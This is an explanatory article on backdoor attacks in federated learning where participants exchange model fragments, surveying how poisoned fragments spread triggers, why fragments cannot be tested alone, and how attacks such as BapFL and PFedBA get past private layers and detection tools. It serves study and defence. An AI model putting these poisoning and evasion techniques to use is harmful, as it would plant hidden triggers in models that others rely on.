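# Checking partial model fragments for hidden backdoors in federated learning

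## How participants train a model by exchanging fragments

In federated learning, many participants train a machine-learning model together while each keeps its own data. The participants may be phones, small devices at the edge of a network, or data centres. They exchange the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, but never the photographs or messages they trained on. In most systems a participant sends a complete set of parameters, but in some it sends only part of the model, called a fragment, which the other participants build into their own models.

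Fragments save bandwidth and memory, but a dishonest participant can hide a backdoor in them. A model with a backdoor behaves normally on ordinary inputs but misbehaves in a way the attacker chose when an input contains a certain pattern. Recipients would like to detect a backdoor before using a fragment, but they can't test the fragment by running it, because a few layers from a neural network don't produce answers by themselves.

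### With and without a server

The usual form of federated learning has a central server. Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018), in *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*, describe a round as follows. The server sends the current joint model to a random subset of participants. Each of them trains it further on private data and returns the difference between the trained copy and the model it received. The server then averages the differences into a new joint model:

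G′ = G + (η/n) · Σ (Lᵢ − G)

Here G is the old joint model, Lᵢ is the trained copy of participant i, n is the total number of participants, and η controls how far the joint model moves in one round. The sum runs over the m participants the server picked. If η = n/m, the new joint model is the average of their copies. A typical use is the next-word predictor on a phone keyboard, which improves from what people type although the text never leaves the phone. The server receives no training data, and secure aggregation, a cryptographic technique, can also hide the individual updates from it.

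Other systems have no server. *Mosaic Learning* (Biswas, Frey and colleagues, 2026) describes decentralized learning, in which each participant trains its own model, sends the result to a few neighbours in a communication network, and averages what it receives with its own model. There is no single joint model, but repeated averaging brings the participants' models closer together. Because no server can screen the contributions, each participant has to decide for itself which ones to accept.

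### Why send only a part

The most obvious reason to exchange fragments is model size. *BR-FEEL* (Qi, Ma and colleagues, 2024) addresses edge devices that cannot train or transmit whole models with billions of parameters. Slow connections make this worse, even for participants with faster ones. *Boosting Asynchronous Decentralized Learning with Model Fragmentation* (Biswas, Pires and colleagues, 2024) tested two existing serverless methods on 60 nodes, half of which had connections five times slower than the rest. The slow connections made the methods take 1.9 and 2.2 times as long to reach 56% accuracy on an image task. The paper's own method, DivShare, lets a slow node deliver at least some pieces of its model on time, and it reached a target accuracy up to 3.9 times faster than one of the two older methods.

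Devices' memory varies as much as their bandwidth. *FedLAGC* (Hu, Liao and colleagues, 2026) tests federated learning on simulated groups of 100 devices. In one group, only ten devices can hold the full model, and forty have room for only 1/64 of it.

Participants also exchange fragments to protect privacy. An observer can sometimes reconstruct the sender's training data from a complete shared model, a technique known as gradient inversion, and a fragment exposes less. In *FLSeg* (Su, Lu and colleagues, 2025), participants exchange model segments to avoid heavy encryption. *UnlinkableDFL* (2026) describes a stricter design, which cuts the parameter list into fixed-size slices and routes each one through a mixnet, a relay network that conceals who sent what. This concealment makes it harder to guard against backdoors, because a recipient who cannot tell which slices came from the same sender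 cannot keep a record of who has behaved well.

Some participants also want a model that suits their own data, so they share the general-purpose layers and keep the rest private. Fragmentation can also improve training itself. In *Mosaic Learning*, participants send each fragment to a different set of neighbours, which spreads more varied information with the same amount of traffic. Biswas and colleagues report that this was up to 12 percentage points more accurate than a leading method that exchanges whole models when participants held very different data, and no less accurate when their data were alike.

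### One round, step by step

Qi, Ma and colleagues, a group based at Shandong University, describe the training round in two 2024 papers, the BR-FEEL paper and its companion, *Backdoor Attack to Giant Model in Fragment-Sharing Federated Learning*. Their systems have no server.

A round begins with local training. Each participant adjusts its complete model, θ, on its own data by gradient descent, taking many small steps that each reduce the error a little.

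Each participant then applies a mask m, a list of zeros and ones as long as the list of parameters θ. Multiplying the two lists position by position gives the fragment θ⊙m, which keeps the parameters where the mask is one and sets the rest to zero. The participant's bandwidth limits the number of ones. Together, the participants' masks must cover every parameter, or some part of the model would never benefit from the exchange.

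The participants then send their fragments to one another, and each embeds what it receives into its own model, the receiving model. It does this one parameter at a time:

new value = (own value + sum of the values received for this parameter) / (1 + number of participants who sent this parameter)

A blank in a fragment means that the participant did not send that parameter, which is different from sending a value of zero. The rule therefore divides by the number of participants who sent it rather than by the total number of participants.

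Suppose that A, B and C share a model with four parameters and that each can afford to send two of them.

| Participant | Values after local training | Mask | Fragment | Values after averaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2, 4, 1, 3 | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 2, 4, –, – | 2, 5, 3, 6 |
| B | 4, 1, 5, 1 | 0, 1, 1, 0 | –, 1, 5, – | 3, 5, 5, 5 |
| C | 6, 10, 3, 9 | 0, 1, 0, 1 | –, 10, –, 9 | 4, 5, 4, 9 |

In A's row, the first parameter stays at 2 because nobody else sent it. All three participants sent the second, so A computes (4 + 1 + 10)/3 = 5. Only B sent the third and only C sent the fourth, so A averages its own value with the one it received, which gives (1 + 5)/2 = 3 and (3 + 9)/2 = 6. The three participants now agree only on the second parameter, so each starts the next round from a different model.

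The example also shows that a single sender can strongly influence a parameter. A changed its fourth parameter from 3 to 6 based only on C's value. When ten participants exchange whole models, each contributes a tenth of every average. But a parameter may have only one outside sender if the masks overlap little, and that sender's value then has half the weight in the average, regardless of how many participants the system has.

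Both papers take masked training from *Theoretical Convergence Guaranteed Resource-Adaptive Federated Learning with Mixed Heterogeneity* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023). Earlier schemes prescribed which part of a model a weak device should train. Wang and colleagues let each device train a submodel of arbitrarily assigned neurons, as many as its resources allow, and a server combines the submodels into one global model. They proved that training still converges at an asymptotically optimal rate, and identified conditions that affect convergence, including the minimum coverage rate, which is roughly how many devices train the least-trained part of the model. In their experiments, training submodels with half the parameters gave accuracy comparable to ordinary federated learning on the full model. Qi and colleagues kept the masks but had each receiver combine the submodels instead of a server.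 This change matters for security because a server that combines submodels ends each round with one complete model that somebody could examine on everyone's behalf.

### What a fragment can consist of

The simplest fragment is a set of whole layers. The experiments in the BR-FEEL paper use ResNet-34, an image-recognition network with an initial convolutional layer, four large blocks and a final classifying layer. Some participants send the initial layer and the first and third blocks, while others send the second and fourth blocks and the classifying layer.

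Some methods divide the model more finely, into individual weights scattered across it. DivShare randomly divides all the parameters into separate groups and sends each group to a few randomly chosen nodes. In FedLAGC, the server decides how much of each layer a device can handle, then picks the parameters with the largest absolute values in that layer. Sending scattered weights requires extra data because the recipient needs their positions as well as their values.

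In a third arrangement, participants share some layers of the model and keep the others private. *FL-PLAS* (2025), a proposed defense against backdoors, splits each local model into a feature extractor, which turns an image into a summary of its features, and a classifier, which turns that summary into an answer. Participants upload only part of the parameters.

With large language models, the fragment is often an adapter, a small set of new parameters that a participant adds to a model whose original weights stay frozen. The usual type is the low-rank adapter (LoRA), a pair of small matrices whose product is added to one of the frozen weight matrices. Participants train and exchange only the adapter, which cannot produce text without the large model.

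### Fragment exchange in current systems

*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes how participants trained a large language model with 72 billion parameters by exchanging fragments over ordinary internet connections. The model was trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens (pieces of text), and anyone with sufficient hardware could join. Each participant trains for 30 steps and calculates how much each parameter has changed. It then divides these changes into chunks of 4,096, sends only the 64 largest from each chunk, and keeps the rest in a local buffer, where they accumulate for later rounds. Each change sent takes 2 bits and its position takes 12, so most of the traffic consists of positions. This scheme compresses communication more than 146-fold.

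*Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), from Google DeepMind and Google Research, divides a model into non-overlapping fragments. Separate computing clusters send these fragments to a central synchronizer at staggered times. For each fragment, the synchronizer merges the copies that arrive in time and sends the result back to the clusters, which overwrite their own versions with it. An earlier design, *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication* (2025), introduced the staggering to lower peak bandwidth. The newer design also lets the other clusters keep training when one cluster's hardware fails.

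Neither system exactly matches the setting of the 2024 papers. In Covenant-72B, every participant begins a round from the same global model, so a validator can measure the error on a small amount of data before and after applying a contribution, and the result holds for everyone. The DiLoCo papers address slow links and failing chips but not malicious clusters. The current systems most similar to the serverless scheme are research designs such as *Mosaic Learning* and DivShare, which their developers have tested on standard academic datasets. In DivShare, Biswas and colleagues assume that every node follows the protocol, and they do not consider poisoning attacks. That is reasonable for studying speed, but other work would have to examine the security of such exchange.

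### Backdoors and the problem of checking

Bagdasaryan and colleagues first described backdoors in federated learning, and their attack worked on whole models. Qi and colleagues give the example of a backdoored classifier that recognises an ordinary stop sign correctly but reads it as a sign to pass when it has a black block on it. The black block is the trigger, the pattern in an input that sets off the backdoor. An attacker can also choose a trigger that occurs naturally in the scene, such as the colour of a car.

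A backdoored model is described by two measures. The attack success rate is the share of inputs with the trigger that get the attacker's chosen answer, and clean accuracy is the share of ordinary inputs that get the right answer. A classifier that labels 97 of 100 plain signs correctly, and labels 99 of 100 signs with the block as "pass", has a clean accuracy of 97% and an attack success rate of 99%. An attacker wants high clean accuracy as well as a high attack success rate, because failures on ordinary inputs would arouse suspicion.

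Qi and colleagues tested whether exchanging fragments is enough to spread a backdoor. Four honest participants and one malicious one each received a share of a dataset of handwritten digits and trained a four-layer network, with the honest participants sharing at most two layers per round. The attack success rate in the honest participants' models climbed towards 100%, while their clean accuracy stayed at about 97%, so ordinary tests would not have revealed the attack. The experiment shows that withholding most of a model does not by itself protect it, but with only five participants, one of them malicious, it is little guide to how often an attack would succeed in a large system.

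A participant who receives a fragment cannot check whether it is reliable by feeding it inputs and looking at the outputs, because a fragment is not a working model. A malicious fragment behaves abnormally only after the participant has embedded it in its own model, which the participant wanted to avoid doing without checking it first. In this account, honest participants have their own clean data but no example of the trigger. They know nothing about the other participants and are not allowed to exchange findings with them, while the attackers may know the whole network and work together.

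The BR-FEEL paper presents this as a constraint on the design of a defence and supports it by reasoning. Its experiments test the defence built in response, which keeps received fragments out of the working model altogether. They don't measure how well a receiver could detect backdoors by checking fragments. The paper does give a reason to doubt that checking would work well. Several attackers may spread one backdoor over several fragments, so a receiver would have to test combinations of fragments, and the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of fragments.

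## Why a fragment cannot be tested on its own

A neural network is a function f(x; θ), where x is an input such as a photograph and θ is the full list of parameters. A fragment contains values for only some of those parameters. If a stands for these values and b for the rest, the function becomes f(x; a, b), and somebody who holds only a can't calculate it for any x. Qi and colleagues call fragments "non-inferable" for this reason. Different choices of b turn the same fragment into different models, so the fragment has no behavior to test until someone chooses b.

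### What each kind of fragment lacks

If a fragment is a complete middle layer, a recipient can at least run it, putting in hundreds of numbers and getting hundreds back. But the earlier layers determine which numbers represent a stop sign, and the later layers determine whether the output leads to "stop" or "pass". Without those layers, the recipient can't tell what the inputs or outputs mean.

A fragment made of scattered weights can't be run on its own. Each artificial neuron multiplies its inputs by weights and adds up the results, and that sum can't be computed if half the weights are missing.

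A final layer produces readable scores for "stop" and "pass", but its inputs are features, not pictures. A black block on a sign affects the final layer only if it changes the features that the receiver's own layers compute from the picture. Those layers can make a large difference. *FL-PLAS*, which aggregates only some of the layers, reports that backdoors worked less well in the local models even when 90% of the participants were malicious.

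Adapters are the exception, because every participant holds the same frozen base model. A recipient can add the adapter to its own copy and get a complete model that it can query. Testing this model is as good as testing any whole model, provided that the recipient then uses it unchanged. If the recipient averages the adapter with others before using it, the resulting model is untested.

### A model small enough to work out by hand

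Suppose that a classifier calculates a score for each traffic sign and answers "stop" if the score is positive and "pass" if it is negative:

score = s + v · relu(u · t)

Here s is the evidence from the sign's ordinary features, and t is 1 if the trigger is present and 0 otherwise. The function relu, a standard component of neural networks, leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. The parameter u arrives in a fragment, while v belongs to the receiver. A malicious sender has chosen u = 5, and an ordinary stop sign gives s = 3.

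| Receiver's v | Score without trigger | Score with trigger | Answer with trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 8 | stop |
| 0 | 3 | 3 | stop |
| −0.5 | 3 | 0.5 | stop |
| −1 | 3 | −2 | pass |

The same u makes one receiver more confident of the right answer, has no effect on another, and makes a third misread the sign. The answer flips whenever v is below −0.6. Without the trigger, all four receivers score 3, so no test on ordinary signs can tell them apart.

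In the table, the receiver adopts u unchanged. If the receiver with v = −1 instead averages the 5 with its own value of 0, it gets u = 2.5, scores 0.5 and still answers "stop". The outcome therefore also depends on the values the receiver previously had in the positions the fragment fills.

### Filling the gaps with zeros or random values

The simplest way to get a running model is to set every missing parameter to zero. In the toy model this means v = 0, so the score stays at 3 however large u is, and the test would pass both u = 5 and u = 5,000. In a plain network, a layer of zeros gives the same output for every picture, so the final answer no longer depends on the picture. Residual networks, such as the ResNet-34 in the BR-FEEL experiments, are less affected. Each of their blocks adds its result to a copy of its input, so a block of zeros mostly passes the input on. The model may still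 run, but without the parts through which the trigger might have worked. Filling in zeros can therefore show, at most, whether a fragment causes trouble without the missing parameters.

Random values avoid this problem. If a tester draws v from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, about 27% of the draws fall below −0.6, so a tester who knew the trigger would soon see the answer flip. However, honest fragments would fail this test too. A parameter that responds strongly to a red border helps recognise stop signs, but if the randomly drawn v is negative, the red border would count as evidence for "pass".

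In real networks, filling in the missing parts with random values often leaves a model that performs too poorly to test. Zhang, Bengio and Singer (2019), in *Are All Layers Created Equal?*, trained complete networks, replaced one layer at a time with fresh random values, and measured accuracy without retraining. In a small, fully connected network for handwritten digits, replacing any one layer reduced accuracy to the level of random guessing. A tester can't identify abnormal behaviour in such a model because there is no normal behaviour to compare it with.

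Some blocks of residual networks tolerated random values. Zhang and colleagues suggest this may be because the copied input outweighs what the block adds. When they reset single blocks to their values from before training, the average error of a 50-layer network rose from 8.4% to 9.8% on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and from 34.7% to 38.5% on the harder ImageNet collection. But they reset only one block at a time in this test, and a fragment may be missing most of the model. A 152-layer network performed poorly when they reset all the layers that could each tolerate being reset alone, although it did much better when they reset only a suitable half of the layers.

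### Borrowing a public model

A more promising remedy is to put the fragment into a complete public model with the same architecture. Such a model gives sensible answers, but it has its own v. If the public model has v = 0 and the receiver has v = −1, a fragment that will later misread signs passes the test. If the values are swapped, a fragment that would do this receiver no harm fails it.

The fragment and the public model may also not fit together. The order of neurons within a layer is arbitrary, so shuffling them and rearranging the next layer's weights to match leaves the network's computation unchanged. Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021) point out in *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations* that plugging layers from one network directly into another fails even when the two differ only by such a shuffle. Averaging their models every round gives participants some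 protection against this, but a public model trained elsewhere has none. Low accuracy in the public model may therefore mean that an honest fragment doesn't fit.

Researchers who compare neural networks get around the mismatch with model stitching, which Lenc and Vedaldi proposed in 2015. They take the first layers of one network and the last layers of another, keep both fixed, and train a small joining layer between them. This layer is usually a simple linear conversion, so that it can translate between the two networks without learning the task itself. Bansal and colleagues joined networks that had started from different random values and trained on CIFAR-10. The combined networks' error rates were at most about 3 percentage points higher than the originals', wherever the join was. First layers from an untrained network did badly, especially when they replaced a large part of the other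 network, which is evidence that the combined networks' accuracy did not come mainly from the joining layer.

If a fragment consists of a model's complete first layers, a recipient can often get it working inside a public model. A middle layer would need a joining layer on each side, and scattered weights have no boundary at which to insert one. Training the whole public model to fit the fragment would not solve this, because Bansal and colleagues found that such training can give good results even with random first layers.

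Even high accuracy in the combination is weak evidence about the fragment. In *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025) trained one network on plain patches of colour and another on grey handwritten digits. They joined the first layers of the colour network to the last layers of the digit network, and the result sorted colours with 100% accuracy, although the digit network had never learned anything about colour. They then replaced the first network with random noise in ten clusters, one for each class, and fed it to the joining layer. The combination still matched the accuracy of the network that supplied the last layers. High accuracy in such a combination therefore doesn't show whether a fragment responds to the shape of a sign or to a black block on it.

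Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023), in *Model Stitching*, joined late layers of one small network to much earlier layers of another with high accuracy. They suggested that the joining layer was producing signals unlike those the next layers normally receive. Balogh and Jelasity (2024), in *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity*, tested this by training detectors to recognise each layer's normal signals. In most cases the detectors could completely separate the joined signals from the normal ones, even though the joined networks had excellent accuracy. In a safety test, the public model may therefore be receiving signals that never occur in ordinary use, and its reaction to a trigger under those conditions is a poor guide to how the real receiver would react.

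Balogh and Jelasity recommend direct matching, which fits the joining layer to reproduce the second network's usual internal signals as closely as possible, without using the correct answers. As a basic check, they tested whether each method rates a layer as most similar to itself. In an 18-layer residual network, direct matching did so every time, compared with 64% of the time for joining layers trained for accuracy.

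Direct matching makes the stand-in more realistic on ordinary inputs, but it doesn't help with the trigger. Suppose that the toy model has a joining weight j:

score = s + v · relu(j · u · t)

The recipient has only clean data, so t is always 0 and j has no effect on the score. Training for accuracy therefore leaves j at its starting value. Direct matching, with the least-squares calculation that Balogh and Jelasity use, sets j to zero, so the trigger's signal never reaches the last layers. In a real network, the trigger may share features with ordinary inputs, so some of its signal would probably reach those layers, but the recipient can't tell how much.

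*Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg, 2025) describes a stricter method. One network was trained on photographs with an added pixel whose colour revealed the class, a cue much like a trigger. Ordinary stitching rated this network's deeper layers as very similar to those of a normal one. For each photograph, the researchers then generated an image from noise that produced nearly the same internal signals in the first network. They trained the joining layer to reproduce the normal network's responses to these images. On real photographs, the measured similarity quickly fell to chance level.

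This result is encouraging because it shows that a test can detect first layers that rely on the wrong cue. But the researchers trained and tested the joining layer with photographs that contained the telltale pixel, and a recipient has no examples of the trigger. Athanasiadis and colleagues also note that there is no independent standard for how similar two networks are, and that they studied only image classifiers.

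Even a public model that closely resembles the recipient's own may respond differently to the trigger. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) argues that close resemblance requires two good joining layers, one in each direction, and it defines similarity relative to a particular task. The receivers with v = 0 and v = −1 would pass this test perfectly on ordinary signs, where they give identical scores, and differ only on the trigger. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023), a survey, notes that stitching also requires extra training and that the results can vary between training runs, which is a drawback for small devices that receive new fragments every round. *Latent Communication in Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) proposes stitching without a trained joining layer, which would avoid that training, but the last layers would still belong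 to somebody else's model.

### Three unknowns instead of one

Someone checking a whole model has everything they need except the trigger. They can run the model on as many altered pictures as they like and look for an alteration that changes its answer. The search may take a long time, but anything they find applies to the model that people will use.

Someone testing a fragment also doesn't know the receiving model or the other fragments that will accompany it. In the toy model, v might come from another participant instead of the receiver. One participant could then send u = 5 and another v = −1, and the two values would produce the backdoor together, although neither does anything without the other. Qi and colleagues describe a backdoor of this kind in their paper on attacks.

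How serious these unknowns are depends on who does the checking. An outside inspector certifying a fragment for everyone would have to consider every model that might receive it and every set of fragments that might come with it. A receiver has its own model and, at the end of a round, all the fragments that have arrived, so it can assemble and run the combination it means to use. The main unknown is then the trigger. If the receiver finds a fault, it still has to try different combinations to tell which fragment is responsible, and its result may not hold in the next round, when both its model and the fragments will have changed. Qi and colleagues are right that a receiver can't verify a fragment by running it, but the receiver can still run the assembled model.

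A checker can still examine the fragment, which is a list of numbers that any recipient can read. In the toy model, reading them is sometimes enough. If u is zero or negative, relu returns zero and the trigger has no effect for any value of v. If the checker knows that no receiver has a v below −1, then any u below 3 is safe for this sign, because the score stays positive. A value of 5 exceeds that limit but doesn't prove malice, since an honest detector of red borders could have the same value. Real networks rarely allow such exact limits because the trigger's signal passes through many layers, but a receiver can compare a fragment's values with its own or with those from other participants.

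## How the receiving model changes what a fragment does

A backdoor that works in the attacker's model may fail in the receiving model. Averaging dilutes the fragment's values, later training on clean data changes them again, and the layers around the fragment have learned from different data. In experiments between 2023 and 2025, the share of a backdoor that survived in the receiving model ranged from almost none to almost all, depending mostly on which layers the attackers could reach and how they had prepared them.

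### One malicious fragment in a ResNet-34

Qi and colleagues call their single-fragment attack the fine-tuning-based backdoor attack (FTBA). They tested it with ten participants, two of them malicious. The participants trained a ResNet-34 on CIFAR-10 and, in separate runs, on CIFAR-100, a similar collection of small photographs in 100 classes. A fifth of the attackers' pictures carried a trigger and a false label. The attackers trained only the layers they would send.

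The team tried four triggers from earlier research. BadNet and Trojan each add a small block of pixels to the image. Blend overlays a picture of Hello Kitty on the whole image, and Adaptive_patch adds a computed pattern that people find harder to see.

With three of these triggers, the attack success rate in the honest participants' models reached nearly 100% within about 20 epochs (an epoch is one pass through the training data). With Blend, it had passed 60% by then and rose above 90% by epoch 100. Clean accuracy stayed above 90% on CIFAR-10 and near 80% on CIFAR-100, close to what the network reaches without an attack. The time scale is uncertain because the set-up is described as 10 rounds of five epochs each, but the graphs run to 100 epochs, which are sometimes called rounds in the text. It is therefore hard to tell how many exchanges a receiver would have before the backdoor took effect.

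Each participant sent the same layers in every round:

| Participants | Layers sent | Share of the network's parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Three honest | Initial layer, first and second blocks | about 6% |
| Two honest | Second block, final layer | about 5% |
| Three honest | First block | about 1% |
| Two malicious | Third and fourth blocks, final layer | about 94% |

The shares in the last column follow from the standard ResNet-34 design with ten output classes. The layout favours the attack because only the two attackers sent the third and fourth blocks, which hold most of the network's parameters. Under the averaging rule, an honest participant's new value for any parameter in those blocks was one-third its own and two-thirds the attackers'. If all ten participants had exchanged whole models, the attackers would have supplied only a fifth of each average. An honest participant that rejected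 the attackers' fragments would have received no outside values for those blocks.

Qi and colleagues describe only this layout for the honest participants. Their results are good evidence that one fragment can carry a working backdoor into a model whose early layers come from elsewhere, but weak evidence about what happens when several honest participants send the same layers as the attacker.

The team varied which layers the attackers poisoned. Poisoning every layer worked no better than poisoning the third and fourth blocks and the final layer. Leaving out the third block made the attack less efficient, and poisoning the final layer alone failed with all four triggers. Clean accuracy was about the same each time, so it did not indicate which attacks had worked.

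Dilution may explain part of the failure in the final layer. Two honest participants also sent that layer, so the attackers supplied only 40% to 50% of each average. But a final layer can react to a trigger only through the features that the receiver's own layers compute, and honest training doesn't teach those layers to produce special features for a photograph with a block of pixels in it.

### Layers that never leave the receiver

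A malicious early layer depends on the later ones in the same way. *Revisiting Personalized Federated Learning* (Qin, Yao and colleagues, 2023) tested whether a receiver can protect itself by keeping some layers private. In personalised federated learning, a server still combines the participants' contributions, but each participant ends up with its own model. The 600 experiments tested four attacks against six such methods on CIFAR-10 and on FEMNIST, a collection of handwritten characters. One participant among 100 or 200 was malicious. It took part in every tenth round and could alter only its training data.

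Four of the methods exchange whole models, which each participant then adapts to its own data. Three of these gave no protection. The fourth, pFedMe, did better when participants trained for three epochs per round, but the attack success rate rose by 15% when they trained for six. A personal model is therefore not enough protection if every layer still incorporates values from other participants.

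The two methods that keep some layers private resisted the attacks much better. In FedRep, each participant keeps its own final classifying layer and shares the rest. The Blend trigger succeeded less than 20% of the time against FedRep, and the other attacks less than 10%. Against ordinary averaging of whole models, Blend succeeded 97.5% of the time in a ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-34. In FedBN, participants keep their batch-normalisation layers, which rescale the signals passing between the other layers. All four attacks succeeded less than 20% of the time against FedBN on the same network.

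To find out why FedRep worked, Qin and colleagues plotted the features its shared layers computed for the training pictures of one malicious and four honest participants. Most pictures with the trigger formed a single cluster. The shared layers had learned to recognise the trigger, but the honest participants' classifiers had never learned to connect that cluster with the attacker's chosen answer. These classifiers were much like the receiver with v = 0 in the toy model.

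FedBN's protection is more fragile because it depends on participants having different normalisation layers. Qin and colleagues suggest that a neuron that responds to the trigger in the attacker's model may not respond after another participant's normalisation layer has rescaled its signal. When they gave every participant a similar mix of pictures, FedBN no longer protected the ResNet-18.

They also tested the two kinds of numbers in a normalisation layer separately. Keeping only the learned scale and shift private protected participants even better than FedBN did. Keeping only the running averages private let the attack success rate rise to 90% on ResNet-18. To use this defence, a receiver therefore needs to know which numbers to withhold. It also needs data that differ from other participants' data, which it can't arrange.

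### Where the backdoor sits

*FL-PLAS* bases its defence on a more direct experiment. It trained one clean network and one backdoored network on handwritten digits, split each into a feature extractor and a classifier, and tested all four combinations of the halves. With the clean classifier, the attack success rate was 10% with either extractor. A clean network should score about that, because a tenth of the digits belong to the attacker's chosen class anyway. With the backdoored classifier, the rate was 100%, even when the extractor was clean.

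This seems to contradict Qi and colleagues, who could not get a backdoor through the final layer alone. Three differences between the experiments could explain this. The digit network has only four layers, and its "classifier" consists of two of them, so it can help recognise the trigger. The trigger was a white square in the corner of the image, which a clean extractor may well pass on as a distinct feature. The recombined networks also received no further training, whereas Qi's honest participants kept correcting their final layers on clean data. However, *FL-PLAS* reports the same pattern for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, where the first two explanations are weaker.

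The recombined digit networks were also 98% to 99% accurate on ordinary digits, which suggests that the two originals had a common starting point. The experiment is therefore a better model of participants who average their networks every round than of a participant who receives a fragment from a stranger.

Both results fit a simple explanation. A backdoor needs some layers that turn the trigger into a recognisable signal and others that turn the signal into the attacker's answer. An attacker who controls only one of these parts has to rely on the clean model for the other, and sometimes the clean model already contains it. For example, a clean extractor may respond distinctively to a white square. A clean classifier already maps certain features to "truck", and attackers learned to exploit this.

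### How later attacks got past private layers

The attacker in Qin's experiments trained its whole model in the usual way on altered data. Its classifier learned to turn the trigger's features into the chosen answer, but that classifier never left the attacker's machine. *BapFL* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2023) studied attackers who also control how they train. These attackers put the whole backdoor in the shared layers, so that a picture with the trigger produces roughly the same features as a genuine picture of the chosen class. An honest participant's classifier then gives the attackers' answer because it has correctly learned to assign such features to that class.

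The experiments had 50 participants, two of them malicious, and every participant kept its classifier private. The attack succeeded on 94% of triggered pictures from MNIST (handwritten digits), 81% from Fashion-MNIST (clothing) and 59% from CIFAR-10. Attackers who only altered their data, as in Qin's experiments, succeeded on 14% of triggered MNIST pictures. Clean accuracy on MNIST was between 98% and 99% with both attacks. One malicious participant was nearly as effective as two, with success rates of 90%, 74% and 54% on the three datasets.

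The success rate depended strongly on how similar the participants' data were. When participants had a fairly similar mix of classes, their classifiers were also similar, and a fragment that worked against one usually worked against the others. Success rates were above 99.9% on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST and 68% on CIFAR-10. With the most uneven mix, they fell to 47%, 36% and 18%, respectively. Private layers therefore still helped protect participants with unusual data but no longer made them safe.

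Lyu, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Lurking in the shadows*, introduced PFedBA, an attack in which the attackers also adjust the trigger. They look for a pattern that the network can learn with little conflict with its ordinary task, so that honest participants' training on clean data doesn't erase it. The team tested ten personalised methods with 100 participants, ten of them malicious. Against FedRep, the attack success rate was 93% on Fashion-MNIST and more than 99% on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and N-BaIoT, a collection of network traffic from household devices. With only five malicious participants, the rate stayed above 70% on the two datasets where the team varied the number of attackers.

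PFedBA also had high success rates against FedBN, but those figures are weak evidence about private normalisation layers. For 11 of the 14 combinations of attack and CIFAR dataset, including the runs with no attack, the results for FedBN and for a method with no private layers are identical to the last decimal. Two different methods are unlikely to produce this by chance. Ye and colleagues provide better evidence, having found that even ordinary data poisoning worked almost as well against FedBN as against full sharing.

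The CIFAR-10 results for private classifiers look contradictory until one sets them beside the conditions of each experiment:

| Experiment | Malicious participants | Private layers | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qin and colleagues, altered data only | 1 of 100, in every tenth round | Final layer | below 20% |
| Ye and colleagues, best older attack | 2 of 50, in every round | Last 5 of 11 layers | about 23% |
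| Ye and colleagues, BapFL | 2 of 50, in every round | Last 5 of 11 layers | 59% |
| Lyu and colleagues, ordinary poisoned training | 10 of 100, picked at random | Classifier | 60% |
| Lyu and colleagues, PFedBA | 10 of 100, picked at random | Classifier | 99% |

The attackers sent about one contribution in 100 in Qin's CIFAR-10 experiments, but two of the five that the server combined in every round of Ye's. This difference matters because BapFL lost much of its effect when the attackers joined only every sixteenth round, although they recovered most of it by enlarging their updates. But the older attacks in Ye's experiments also sent two of the five contributions in every round and still did far worse than BapFL, so most of that gap must come from how the attackers prepared the shared layers.

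The fourth row of the table is the most troubling for the defence because the attack involves no special preparation. Ordinary poisoned training succeeded more often against a private classifier than against full sharing followed by local retraining on both CIFAR-10 (60% against 44%) and CIFAR-100 (85% against 82%). The private classifier helped on the other two datasets, where it lowered the success rate from 50% to 29% and from 93% to 61%. An obvious reason for the difference from Qin's results is that this test used ten attackers instead of one. The trigger may be another reason, since it was an 8 by 8 pixel patch in the middle of the picture, while Qin's BadNet trigger was a 3 by 3 pixel grid in a corner.

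Qin and colleagues seem to have correctly described a weak attacker. Their finding still applies to a participant whose data somebody has tampered with, but not to one that controls its own training and knows that the others keep their classifiers private.

### Retraining the private layers

A receiver that shares every layer can still replace its classifier afterwards. Qin and colleagues propose a defence called Simple-Tuning, in which each participant resets its final layer to fresh random values and retrains it on its own clean data, leaving the other layers as they are. They applied it to models that had learned a backdoor through ordinary averaging on CIFAR-10:

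| Network and trigger | Before | Retrained without a reset | Simple-Tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, BadNet | 89.2% | 90.1% | 39.3% |
| ResNet-18, Blend | 97.5% | 97.4% | 47.2% |
| Small network, BadNet | 76.5% | 71.0% | 6.4% |
| Small network, Blend | 76.7% | 77.1% | 13.8% |

The figures are attack success rates. Simple-Tuning raised clean accuracy by 1.6 to 3 percentage points, so the defence's only drawback in these tests was some extra computation. The third column shows that the reset is essential. Clean pictures never activate the trigger's features, so training on them does not push the classifier to unlearn its response to those features. Retraining the entire network didn't help either. In the small network, 50 epochs of retraining left the Blend trigger's success rate unchanged.

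Simple-Tuning has the same weakness as a private classifier. If the shared layers give triggered images the features of a genuine class, a new classifier trained only on clean data will still assign those images the attackers' label. Ye and colleagues confirmed this on MNIST, where Simple-Tuning reduced the success rate of ordinary data poisoning from 14% to 5%, but that of BapFL only from 94% to 89%.

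Lyu and colleagues tested two more elaborate tools that a participant can apply to its own finished model. Neural Cleanse tries to reconstruct the trigger from clean data and then remove the backdoor, and Neural Attention Distillation tries to weaken the connections a backdoor uses. On Fashion-MNIST, with private classifiers in place, the PFedBA attack still succeeded 77% of the time after Neural Cleanse and 85% after Neural Attention Distillation. On the network-traffic data, it succeeded about 94% of the time after either tool. Older attacks did much worse, succeeding at most 40% of the time against Neural Cleanse in any test on these two datasets. A receiver that finds nothing with such a tool has therefore ruled out some backdoors, but not one whose trigger the attackers fitted to the network.

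### How much of the model to keep

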